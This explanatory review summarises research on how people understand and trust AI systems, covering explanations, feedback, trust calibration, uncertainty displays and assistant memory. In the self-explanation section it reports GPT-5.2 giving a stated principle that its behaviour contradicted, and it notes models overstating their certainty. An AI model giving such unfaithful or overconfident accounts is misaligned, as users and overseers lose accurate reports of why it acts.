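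Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people reading explanations of an AI system. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Shaded cells showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the prediction from an average of 32%. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. The shading used Shapley values, a method from game theory that splits the full difference between a prediction and the average among the inputs.

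Forty people took part with a researcher present and 107 did so online. At each stage, they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

| Stage | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output in eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
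| After seeing how many they got right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Online participants rated their understanding of the model higher after reading the explanations, but after seeing their results on the eight questions, they rated it lower than before they had read any. They answered an average of 2.7 questions correctly, and participants with a researcher present answered 2.9. Guessing would have given about 1.9.

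Describing the model in writing noticeably lowered people's ratings of their own understanding only when a researcher was present. These participants had also spent longer exploring the explanations (9.8 minutes, compared with 3.8), so asking users to explain the system to themselves may do little if they are in a hurry. Checking their predictions against the system's answers lowered the ratings whether or not a researcher was present.

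The people who thought aloud while exploring the table understood the reasons for individual loans, but struggled to tell which of these applied generally. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that the borrower's gender had also mattered. Shapley values make such mistakes more likely because they give each input one number per case, even when its effect depends on the other inputs.

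Chromik and colleagues tested only people who had seen the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations improved predictions. Some of the final drop may also be disappointment at a low mark in a hard test. The gap between confidence and performance is clearer, and fits the 2026 experiment in which people's ratings of their own understanding hardly matched how well they predicted an AI's decisions.

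### When the system's reasons influence the teacher

An explanation can also affect the feedback itself. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, asked 36 online workers to teach a program to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The program used active learning, in which the program selects the cases for people to label, usually those where its predictions are least certain. A third of the workers only labelled the cases, a third saw the program's prediction first, and a third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that had influenced it most. Each worker taught one version of the program that had barely been trained and another that had already been trained on 200 correct labels, with 20 cases for each.

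The researchers tested for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion one has seen. With the more mature program, people who could not see its predictions gave the same answer as the program 48% of the time. This rose to 56% for those who saw the prediction and 60% for those who also saw the reasons for it.

Whether explanations improved the labels depended on how well people knew the task. Compared with seeing only the prediction, seeing the reasons helped people who had done well in practice trials to label more accurately, but made those who had done badly less accurate and more likely to accept a wrong prediction. Ghai and colleagues had expected explanations to help less knowledgeable people most. Each condition had 12 people, so each half of a group had only about six, and the finding needs repeating. The difference in labeling didn't measurably affect what the program learned,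 since its accuracy improved by similar amounts in all three conditions.

Anchoring would be a particular problem for feedback because the system needs correcting most where its reasons are wrong. Someone who doesn't know the subject may read a plausible chart and confirm the mistake, and the system then treats that confirmation as new evidence. Still, people on average rated the reasons for correct predictions higher than the reasons for incorrect ones, so they were not simply persuaded by whatever they saw.

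The workers could also comment on the program's reasons, and the most common request, in 81 of 258 comments, was to change a weight, usually for just one feature. Another 28 comments asked to add a feature, remove one or reverse its effect, often with surprise at the role of race or gender. Workers who saw only predictions had mostly written about the person's job, so the chart helped people notice inputs they would not have thought of.

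In some comments, workers asked for things that a bar for each feature can't express, such as giving years of education less weight above a certain age. In others, they were confused about the program's starting point. One worker objected that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000" when the program had predicted less. The program started from the fact that most people earn less than that, which the chart showed as a separate bar. EluciDebug's users had the same difficulty with folder size. Both interfaces displayed this information, but people seem to look for reasons in the individual case rather than in how common each answer is.

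### Heat maps for people teaching image recognizers

Someone who trains a recognizer on photos of a cumin jar in front of a black stove needs to know whether it has learned the jar or the stove. A heat map appears to show this directly. Zhou and Yatani (2021), in *Enhancing Model Assessment in Vision-based Interactive Machine Teaching*, added one to a tool that lets people train a recognizer by holding objects up to a webcam. Training on 90 pictures took two to three seconds on ordinary laptops, and coloured patches on the live video then marked the areas that affected the recognizer's output.

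In one case, the recognizer correctly identified a cup with 72% confidence, but the patches lay over the user's neck and face mask, which had been in the training pictures along with the cup. The confidence score didn't reveal this, since it was almost as high when the recognizer used the cup itself. This example comes from an informal trial, so it doesn't show how often users would notice such a problem or know how to fix it.

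Later work suggests that the problem is common. In *Exploiting and Guiding User Interaction in Interactive Machine Teaching* (Zhou, 2022), 12 people without AI experience trained object recognizers in four ways. When participants just showed the object, which is the usual method, the recognizers identified objects correctly 85% of the time. But the image areas the recognizers relied on matched the object poorly, scoring 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

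Zhou's remedy, LookHere, lets users indicate the object while they teach. When someone holds an object or points at it, the program outlines it on the screen and saves the outline with the picture. This raised the match to 0.61, while accuracy in naming objects stayed about the same (82%). Teaching took 104 seconds instead of 67. Marking the objects by hand afterwards gave a better match (0.72 to 0.73) but took 20 to 25 minutes. LookHere therefore prevented much of the problem without relying on users to spot it in a heat map.

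The evidence is mixed on whether people can spot when a model relies on the wrong feature. In a test by Ribeiro and colleagues, described in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations*, the researchers deliberately trained a program to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow behind the wolves. People trusted the program less after seeing which parts of the pictures it used. However, the fault was obvious, and there were only two possible answers.

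*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) concludes that explanations may not reveal a fault that nobody has told the user to look for. In the study, 200 people used explanations to judge whether a program that identified dog breeds was reliable enough to use. The researchers warned only one group that the program might rely on misleading signals. About half of the participants had trained a model before, so complete beginners might do worse.

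*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews experiments with heat maps, including one by Achtibat and colleagues in which the maps could mislead people looking for faults in a model. The most helpful explanations showed what the model had detected as well as where. A highlighted patch over a cup doesn't show whether the model responds to the cup's shape or to the logo printed on it, and a user who sees the patch in the right place may stop checking.

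A teaching tool could also ask users directly about the highlighted area. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) asked online workers whether a highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and flagged the feature as a possible fault if most workers chose one of the last two. This question is easier to answer than whether a program is reliable, and it requires no knowledge of how recognizers fail.

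### Asking a language model for its reasons

EluciDebug's explanations came from the numbers that its filter used. A chat assistant has no list of word weights to display. It can describe its reasons in plain language when asked, but that description is also generated text and may not reflect what produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that both answers and explanations can change when someone asks the same question again, and that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate.

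An explanation that is not literally true could still help people predict what a model will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 people. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, then predicted its answer to a related question. They did this with and without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. This difference of about 15 correct predictions in 700 could easily be chance.

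The participants' written reasons suggest when explanations help. People did well if the explanation stated a rule that also answered the new question. Explanations often didn't mention the condition that had changed, and some included a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One person read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and took it as evidence of how the model would judge police officers.

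AI systems seem to get more out of these explanations than people do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. Other AI models predicted each model's answer to one case from its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

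gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in accuracy. A rise from 80% to 86%, for example, is 30% of the possible improvement (0.06/0.20). A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

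By the same formula, the people in Hong and Roth's study gained about 5%. The two figures come from different models and questions, but Hong and Roth also had AI judges predict GPT-4's answers, and the judges' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that AI predictors can bypass the explanation. Results from AI predictors therefore can't show what an ordinary user would learn.

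How much explanations help also depends on the task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped users predict how a model would summarize news, but left much room for improvement when it gave medical suggestions. A user who learns that a model puts the most recent event first can apply this to any article, but the reason for one medical suggestion may be little help in predicting the next.

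In Mayne and colleagues' tests, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five AI predictors got the related case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered into the men.

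A user could not have corrected this by editing the explanation. Telling the model to ignore gender would add a new instruction, with the same uncertain scope as any other, but would not change whatever had produced the choice. The notes that some assistants keep about their users are closer to EluciDebug's bars, because editing or deleting a note changes the model's input.

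## How giving feedback affects trust, and whether that trust is accurate

After correcting a system, a user has to decide how far to rely on it next time, which depends partly on trust. Lee and See defined trust in 2004 as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an answer or letting the system do a task without checking its work. People can rely on a system without trusting it, as a traveller may doubt a translation app but still use it because nobody nearby speaks both languages.

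Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task, so a rise in trust is an improvement only if the person trusted the system too little before.

One way to check calibration is to compare a person's estimate of the system's accuracy with the true figure:

error = estimated accuracy − actual accuracy

If a system is right 80% of the time, an estimate of 90% gives an error of +10 points, and an estimate of 65% gives −15. Researchers can also compare how often a person follows the system when it is right and when it is wrong:

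difference = share of right answers followed − share of wrong answers followed

Someone who accepts all of a system's answers scores 0, and someone who accepts only the right ones scores 100. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from a system that is right on 80 of them.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the system's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Right answers followed | 76 of 80 (95%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
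| Wrong answers followed | 19 of 20 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Difference | 0 points | 55 points |
| Final answers correct | 77 | 88 |

Both have estimated the accuracy perfectly, but only Ben can tell which answers to doubt. Ana would have done slightly better by accepting everything.

Many studies measure trust with a questionnaire that asks users to rate statements such as "The system performs reliably" from 1 to 7. These ratings can't directly show whether users' trust matches the system's accuracy, because a rating of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. But if two groups have watched a system perform equally well and one trusts it less, the reason must be something other than its performance.

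### Correcting a face detector

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) compared two groups of online workers, 153 people in all. Each worker reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds. A system had supposedly drawn a box around every face, but it had missed some faces and put boxes around other objects. Half of the workers only marked each result as right or wrong, and believed their replies would go to the researchers. The others also corrected the boxes, and believed the system would learn from this between rounds. A 45-second pause after each round made this more convincing, but the researchers had prepared all the boxes beforehand.

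The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. Each person saw 18 errors in total. Honeycutt and colleagues expected people who gave feedback to trust an improving system more and an unresponsive one less, because people trust team leaders more when their input is considered and less when it is ignored.

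The people who corrected boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less, whether or not the system improved. The effects were small. Giving feedback accounted for about 3.5% of the variation in the errors in people's estimates and 4.9% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that mistakes became more memorable because correcting a box takes longer than agreeing with one. The extra work may also have annoyed people.

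Among people who gave feedback, those who saw accuracy rise agreed more strongly that the system had used their input correctly than those who saw no change. The system had not used anyone's input, so the coincidental improvement strengthened a false belief that it had learned from their feedback.

However, one group did more correcting than the other, and only that group thought the system was learning. Either difference could have lowered its trust.

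### Three experiments with a system that stayed the same

In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these two possibilities and then tried a different task. Accuracy stayed at 80% in all three rounds of every experiment, and the updates were again fake.

| | Faces | Textbook passages in a fixed order | Textbook passages in varied order |
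|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 online workers | 144 online workers | 94 computer science students |
| Items per round | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Estimated accuracy over the rounds | Fell | Rose | Rose |
| Variation in estimates due to the round | 2.2% | 16.6% | 4.5% |
| Effect of feedback type on estimates | Not significant (p = 0.050) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect of feedback type on trust | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

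In the face experiment, one group marked results as right or wrong, and the other also corrected the boxes. Half of each group was told that the system would learn from their feedback. Being told this made no significant difference to any measure, but participants may not have fully believed it. Those who were told rated their agreement that the system used their feedback correctly at an average of only 4.7 out of 7.

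People who had corrected boxes differed significantly from those who had not on only one measure, and that difference was barely significant. When asked at the end how the system had changed, those who had corrected boxes gave more negative answers. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the type of feedback had no effect. For estimated accuracy, the paper reports p = 0.050 and treats the result as non-significant, but the test statistic it reports (F = 3.71) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.057.

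In 2020, giving feedback had no significant effect on answers to the same question, but it did affect estimated accuracy and trust. Both studies suggest that correcting boxes leaves a worse impression, but they differ on which measures show this. They also aren't independent, because the newer experiment uses data from the older one for two of its four groups. Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy on the face task. That was the result in 2020, but the 2026 analysis doesn't establish it.

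For the other two experiments, the researchers trained a naive Bayes program to decide whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook. It highlighted the five words that counted most in each decision. To give people something to correct, they trained it on only the first 70% of each book and reversed the weights of "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so that these words counted as evidence for history. Some participants corrected the program's labels, and others also changed its list of words. Both groups believed the program would update. A third group thought they were only checking its quality for the researchers.

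All three groups gave higher estimates of accuracy as the rounds went on, including the people who had no reason to expect the model to learn. The rise was smaller in a repeat experiment that varied the order of the passages. The fixed order may therefore have caused part of the original rise, although the second experiment also used different people.

These changes over time are the paper's clearest evidence of poor calibration. The true accuracy stayed constant, so a group whose average estimate changed must have been wrong in at least one round.

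### Does subjectivity explain the difference?

Honeycutt and colleagues think that the two tasks had opposite results because one was more subjective. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so the mistakes people correct are obvious. The choice of the five words that best identify a history passage is partly a matter of opinion. Choosing them may feel more like teaching the program one's own view, and people may also come to accept the program's view.

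That is plausible, but the tasks differed in other ways too. The text program showed reasons for its answers, while the face detection system drew a box without showing why it had detected a face. People also reviewed half as many passages as photographs.

The results for text fit the explanation poorly in one respect, because people who gave no feedback also thought that the program was improving. The experience of shaping it can't have been necessary for that belief. However, they did rate the relevance of its words and could have come to accept its reasons that way. Whether a passage comes from a history book is as objective as whether a box contains a face, yet people who corrected the passage labels didn't give significantly lower estimates than people who gave no feedback. Correcting a label takes less work than redrawing a box, so effort might explain the difference just as well as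 subjectivity does.

The researchers acknowledge that they didn't vary subjectivity directly. They could do so by giving everyone the same task and the same amount of correcting, but varying whether the corrections have a single right answer. Objective corrections don't always reduce trust, since Smith-Renner and colleagues found more trust among people who could correct their weaker email sorter.

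### Why a little control makes people readier to use an algorithm

Honeycutt's experiments required people to give feedback, and every correction drew attention to a definite error. Being able to adjust an uncertain forecast can have the opposite effect on trust. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, so they often choose the human even after seeing the algorithm do better.

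The same researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test from nine facts about each student, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Before starting, they chose between using their own forecasts and using those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. This rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts. A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much control people had over the forecasts.

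| Largest change allowed to each forecast | People who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

This willingness doesn't look calibrated. The model was equally accurate in every group, and changing its forecasts by 2 percentiles could reduce its average error only from 17.5 to 15.5, even if every change was in the right direction. Yet people limited to changes of that size were about as willing to use the model as people who could make changes five times as large. In a further experiment, allowing small adjustments also raised the share of people willing to use another participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%. So control seems to make an imperfect source more acceptable, whether or not it is an algorithm.

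Choosing to use the model made participants' forecasts more accurate, because the model was better at the task than they were. In a third experiment, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles in the second round were off by an average of 17.9 percentiles. Those who used the model's forecasts unchanged were off by 18.2, those who could adjust them without limit by 20.3, and those who relied on their own forecasts by 24.5. If the model had been worse than its users, choosing it would have made their forecasts less accurate. The main experiments used only one model, so they can't show whether people would have noticed that a model was worse.

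Having control also changed people's opinion of the model. Of those who could adjust its forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use it without changes in the second, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its forecasts. Part of this difference may come from what people learned about their own forecasting. As Dietvorst and colleagues point out, those who couldn't adjust the model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they got no feedback on how well they would have done.

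The model didn't learn from any of these adjustments. A correction button might have a similar effect in a product that never uses the corrections, although these experiments didn't test that.

### When an update breaks a user's mental model

If a system does learn, an update can move its failures away from where users have learned to expect them. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns that it is reliable for elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate, but its errors are among the elderly. The doctor doesn't know this and follows its bad advice.

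Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A compatibility score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. In a game built to test how much compatibility matters, online workers checked objects for defects with an AI assistant named Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or pay to have the correct answer computed, for a net gain of zero. Workers could not learn to spot the defects themselves, but they could learn where Marvin failed, such as on objects that were both blue and square.

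Under the game's payoffs, a better assistant can leave its user worse off. Suppose there are 100 objects, including 20 blue squares and 15 red circles. The old version of the assistant is wrong on all the blue squares and right on everything else. A worker who has learned this accepts its answer for the other 80 objects.

| | Old version | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
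| Errors | 20 blue squares | 15 of the 20 blue squares | 15 red circles |
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Compatibility | – | 80/80 = 1 | 65/80 = 0.81 |
| Earnings if the worker keeps the old habit | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| Earnings once the worker knows the new errors | – | $3.40 | $3.40 |

After the incompatible update, a worker who keeps the old habit earns 65 × 4 = 260 cents from right answers and loses 15 × 16 = 240 cents on the red circles. Nearly all the earnings are gone, even though accuracy has risen by 5 points. Earnings recover only when the worker notices the new pattern and changes habits.

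The real workers had a similar but less extreme experience. They checked 150 objects, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. When the update introduced new errors, workers did worse than they would have with no update. They did better when it only removed old errors.

Ordinary retraining does little to prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained programs to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always improved overall performance, but compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

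Their remedy is to make new errors more costly during training:

total penalty = usual penalty + λ × (usual penalty on cases the old version got right)

A higher λ (lambda) preserves more of the old model's correct predictions, but beyond a certain point it reduces accuracy. Because this loss starts small, a developer can often make an update more compatible without giving up much accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits this trade-off to individual users, since a new error does most harm where a particular person has stopped checking.

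A user's own feedback can cause the same disruption. Moving the email about a family gathering also changed how the filter treated "Friday", and someone who had learned to trust it with Friday's work emails would have had no warning. If a company trains a shared model on many people's feedback, corrections from strangers can also change where the model makes errors. Users of a chat assistant may have fewer firm habits than the workers in Bansal's study, whose assistant failed according to a simple rule and who saw the payoff after every choice. But chat users would also find it harder to notice that the errors had changed.

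### Telling users how sure a language model is

A system could save users some of this work by stating how sure it is of each answer. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable statements of uncertainty improved trust, satisfaction and accuracy. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but…" made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective.

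Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty would help. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no such information, one saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, one saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and one saw uncertain words shaded in red. Everyone could follow links or search the web before giving a final answer.

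| Uncertainty shown | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Difference | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points | 65.7% |
| For the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points | 61.7% |
| For each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points | 64.6% |
| For each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points | 64.8% |

Shading individual words made people follow the model more, but by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, so they didn't get better at picking out its errors. The score for the whole answer seems to have made people worse at picking out errors, but the differences between groups in this ability were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in final accuracy.

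People who saw a score for each step followed fewer links and searched the web less than those who didn't, perhaps because they felt the checking had already been done. They were also less confident in their final answers. Checking less is risky if the scores are unreliable, and the researchers deliberately did not select answers with good scores, because models often overstate their certainty. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to typical uncertainty scores, and better ones might have helped more. Participants also had degrees and experience with language models, so other users might react differently.

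People also disagree about what a confidence score means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, which would make further checking seem pointless. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

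In a survey of 1,000 people in the United States who used AI at least monthly, Warren and colleagues found that one of the least common ways of checking a chatbot's answer was to ask it how confident it was. Looking things up online was more common. Nearly everyone said they checked answers at least sometimes, but only 14 people said they always did.

The researchers then showed 5,151 people one chatbot exchange each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a high or low confidence rating, some saw sources, and some saw neither. The ratings and sources slightly changed people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers regardless of whether they saw ratings or sources.

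The interviewees expected to forgive a wrong answer given with low confidence but be angry about one given with high confidence. The experiment instead suggests that whether the answer is right matters more than the stated confidence, at least after a single answer. But one answer can't show whether a confidence score deserves trust. A chatbot that reports 85% confidence should be wrong about three times in twenty, and a user can check this only by tracking many answers.

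User feedback may be part of why models sound too sure. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a suggestion by Zhou and colleagues that people prefer answers that sound certain, and that training on these preferences makes models express less doubt. If so, someone who picks the more confident of two answers may make it slightly harder for other users to tell when the model is uncertain.

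## What assistants remember about a user, and what users think they remember

Information an assistant stores about a user can affect many later answers, often with no sign on the screen. To predict these effects, the user has to know what the assistant saved and when it will use it. Many people misjudge both, and deleting a memory often does less than they expect.

### From a remark to a later prompt

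Suppose someone asks a chat assistant for a salad without spinach and mentions that they have started taking warfarin, a blood thinner. In a typical design, the remark then goes through five steps:

1. The message reaches the model as part of the current conversation.
2. The model, or a separate program that reads the conversation, judges whether anything in it will be useful later. The user may have asked the assistant to remember it, but this isn't necessary.
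3. The system stores a short note in its own words, such as "User takes warfarin". The full conversation usually stays in the chat history as well.
4. Weeks later, the user asks what to cook. The system searches its notes, and sometimes old chats, for text related to the request.
5. The software adds what it found to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from the combined text.

Storing and searching memories doesn't change the model's parameters. In *HEAMS*, a set of tests for memory systems, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) call the storing step "retain" and the searching step "recall". Their framework also has a "delete" operation and a "consolidate" operation, which merges duplicate memories and resolves contradictions. A memory can therefore change long after the conversation it came from.

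A stored note has no effect if the search misses it. Several of the systems that Goel and colleagues tested search by embedding, which means turning each text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare two lists, a and b, is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists if one draws them as arrows. A result near 1 means that the texts are closely related. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses only two, one for food and one for health.

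| Text | Food | Health | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request: "What should I cook tonight?" | 1 | 0.1 | – |
| Note: owns a slow cooker | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Note: is vegetarian | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| Note: takes warfarin | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.21 |

A system that retrieves only the two closest notes will leave out the note about warfarin. People who take warfarin need to keep their intake of leafy greens steady, so this may be the most important note for a vegetarian dinner. The user told the assistant about the warfarin and the system stored it, but it doesn't affect the answer. Models also make the opposite error of using a memory where it doesn't belong, such as putting a remembered nickname into a letter to an insurance agent.

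### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

All three major assistants now save some information without being asked, and their designs have changed recently. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, called saved memories, that the model wrote during a conversation. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the current version, this list depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which composes memories from many past chats. The 2026 version builds on this process and updates memories as time passes, so a planned trip is later recorded as a past one.

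ChatGPT can also draw on custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use.

Claude saves its notes as separate topics while the user is chatting. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude should use the new date in the next conversation. The settings page lists every topic, and the user can edit or delete each one. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats. By default, Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health, so it should not store the remark about warfarin unless the user has changed that setting. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*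 gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude will remember for meal planning only after the user opts in.

Gemini users can save facts by typing them into the settings or asking in a chat. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* suggests entries such as "Remember that I don't own a car." Gemini can also use past chats, a setting that is on by default in the UK, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Another feature, Personal Intelligence, can draw on Gmail, Google Photos, searches and YouTube history if the user connects them. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists chat summaries and "personalized insights" among the Gemini-generated material that Google collects.

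The same information can be stored in several places, so deleting one copy may leave others. The table is based on the companies' own descriptions of how deletion should work, not on tests of whether it does.

| What the user does | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the stored note | The old chat still contains the information, and ChatGPT may use it | A search may still find the old chat | Old chats may still contain the information |
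| Deletes the chat | A separate saved memory remains | Saved topics remain | A connected app may still supply the information |
| Removes it completely | Deletes the note, the chat and any copies in files or connected apps | Deletes the topic and the chat | Deletes the saved note and every chat with the information, and disconnects the app |

Deleting a note keeps it out of later prompts but doesn't always end its influence, and turning memory off may not either. If someone turns ChatGPT's memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up, but doesn't delete the source. In Gemini, a user can turn Personal Intelligence off in the middle of a chat, but the earlier part of that chat still counts as context. Google also warns that after someone deletes an email from Gmail,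 Gemini's answers may take days to reflect the change.

The companies may also keep copies that the user can't see. OpenAI may hold logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. On personal accounts, OpenAI may train models on chats and remembered information if the user leaves the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on. Deleting a saved memory would not reverse any effect it had already had on a trained model's parameters.

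Even a correct belief about deletion can become outdated. In Claude's older memory system, which Anthropic still offers on Enterprise plans, deleting a conversation removes it from the memory summary within 24 hours. In the current system, notes from a deleted conversation remain until the user deletes them separately. A user of the current system who still follows the old rule will leave behind notes they think they have deleted. The doctor in Bansal and colleagues' example had the same problem when an update changed which patients the software got wrong.

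### Four beliefs about memory

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, published in August 2025, reports interviews with 18 people in China about how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. The interviews predate the latest changes to that memory. Participants were aged 19 to 27, and many had studied engineering, computing or design. The researchers sorted their beliefs into four mental models.

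A substantial group of users thought the assistant's memory was erased when a chat ended. One said it could be maintained only "in the same dialogue window". People who believe this may share things they expect the assistant to forget. They may also start a new chat to get rid of an instruction that the model keeps following badly. This removes the old conversation from the prompt, but the instruction may return if the system has saved it as a note. The belief was correct for chatbots without memory, so some people may not have noticed the change.

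Other participants thought that memory was part of the model's training data. One wondered if the company relabelled old chats and fed them back into the model. This belief made people worry that private or confidential information would permanently enter a public system and reach other users. They had confused memory with training, which is a separate process. A company may train on chats when a user's settings allow it, but a saved note is added only to that user's prompts, and the user can delete it. Someone who thinks the note is already part of the model may see no reason to delete it.

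A third group, often with some technical experience, saw memory as an active process that selects or summarizes information. In the simplest version of this view, earlier text is added before each new question, which is roughly what happens within a single chat. In the most detailed version, the model extracts the points it needs and puts them "in a separate 'memory'", which is close to how saved notes work. People with this last view have a reason to check which points the model saved, and to say "remember this" when something matters.

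In the remaining category, participants admitted they had no mental model of memory. One didn't know whether ChatGPT had a memory function, and another thought the term referred to uploading a document. An AI researcher in the group had never used the feature. People who don't know about memory are unlikely to look for its settings, but they are also less likely to rely on a false belief, such as that a new chat always starts from nothing.

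Across the four groups, participants protected themselves by withholding information, disguising details or avoiding the feature. These precautions don't require knowing how memory works, but participants who took them lost some of the help they wanted from it, such as not having to repeat the background to a long assignment. With only 18 participants, the study can't show how common each belief is.

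### What ChatGPT saved

The first of these beliefs is easy to check against records, because ChatGPT users can download their data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed the histories of 80 regular users, most of them in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. The records contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users, or about 32 each.

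For each entry, the researchers checked whether the user's preceding message contained a phrase such as "remember", "note that", "save" or "forget". Only 84 entries followed such a message, and the researchers concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without a request. Only 25 people had made a detected request, so most users with memories had apparently never asked for any.

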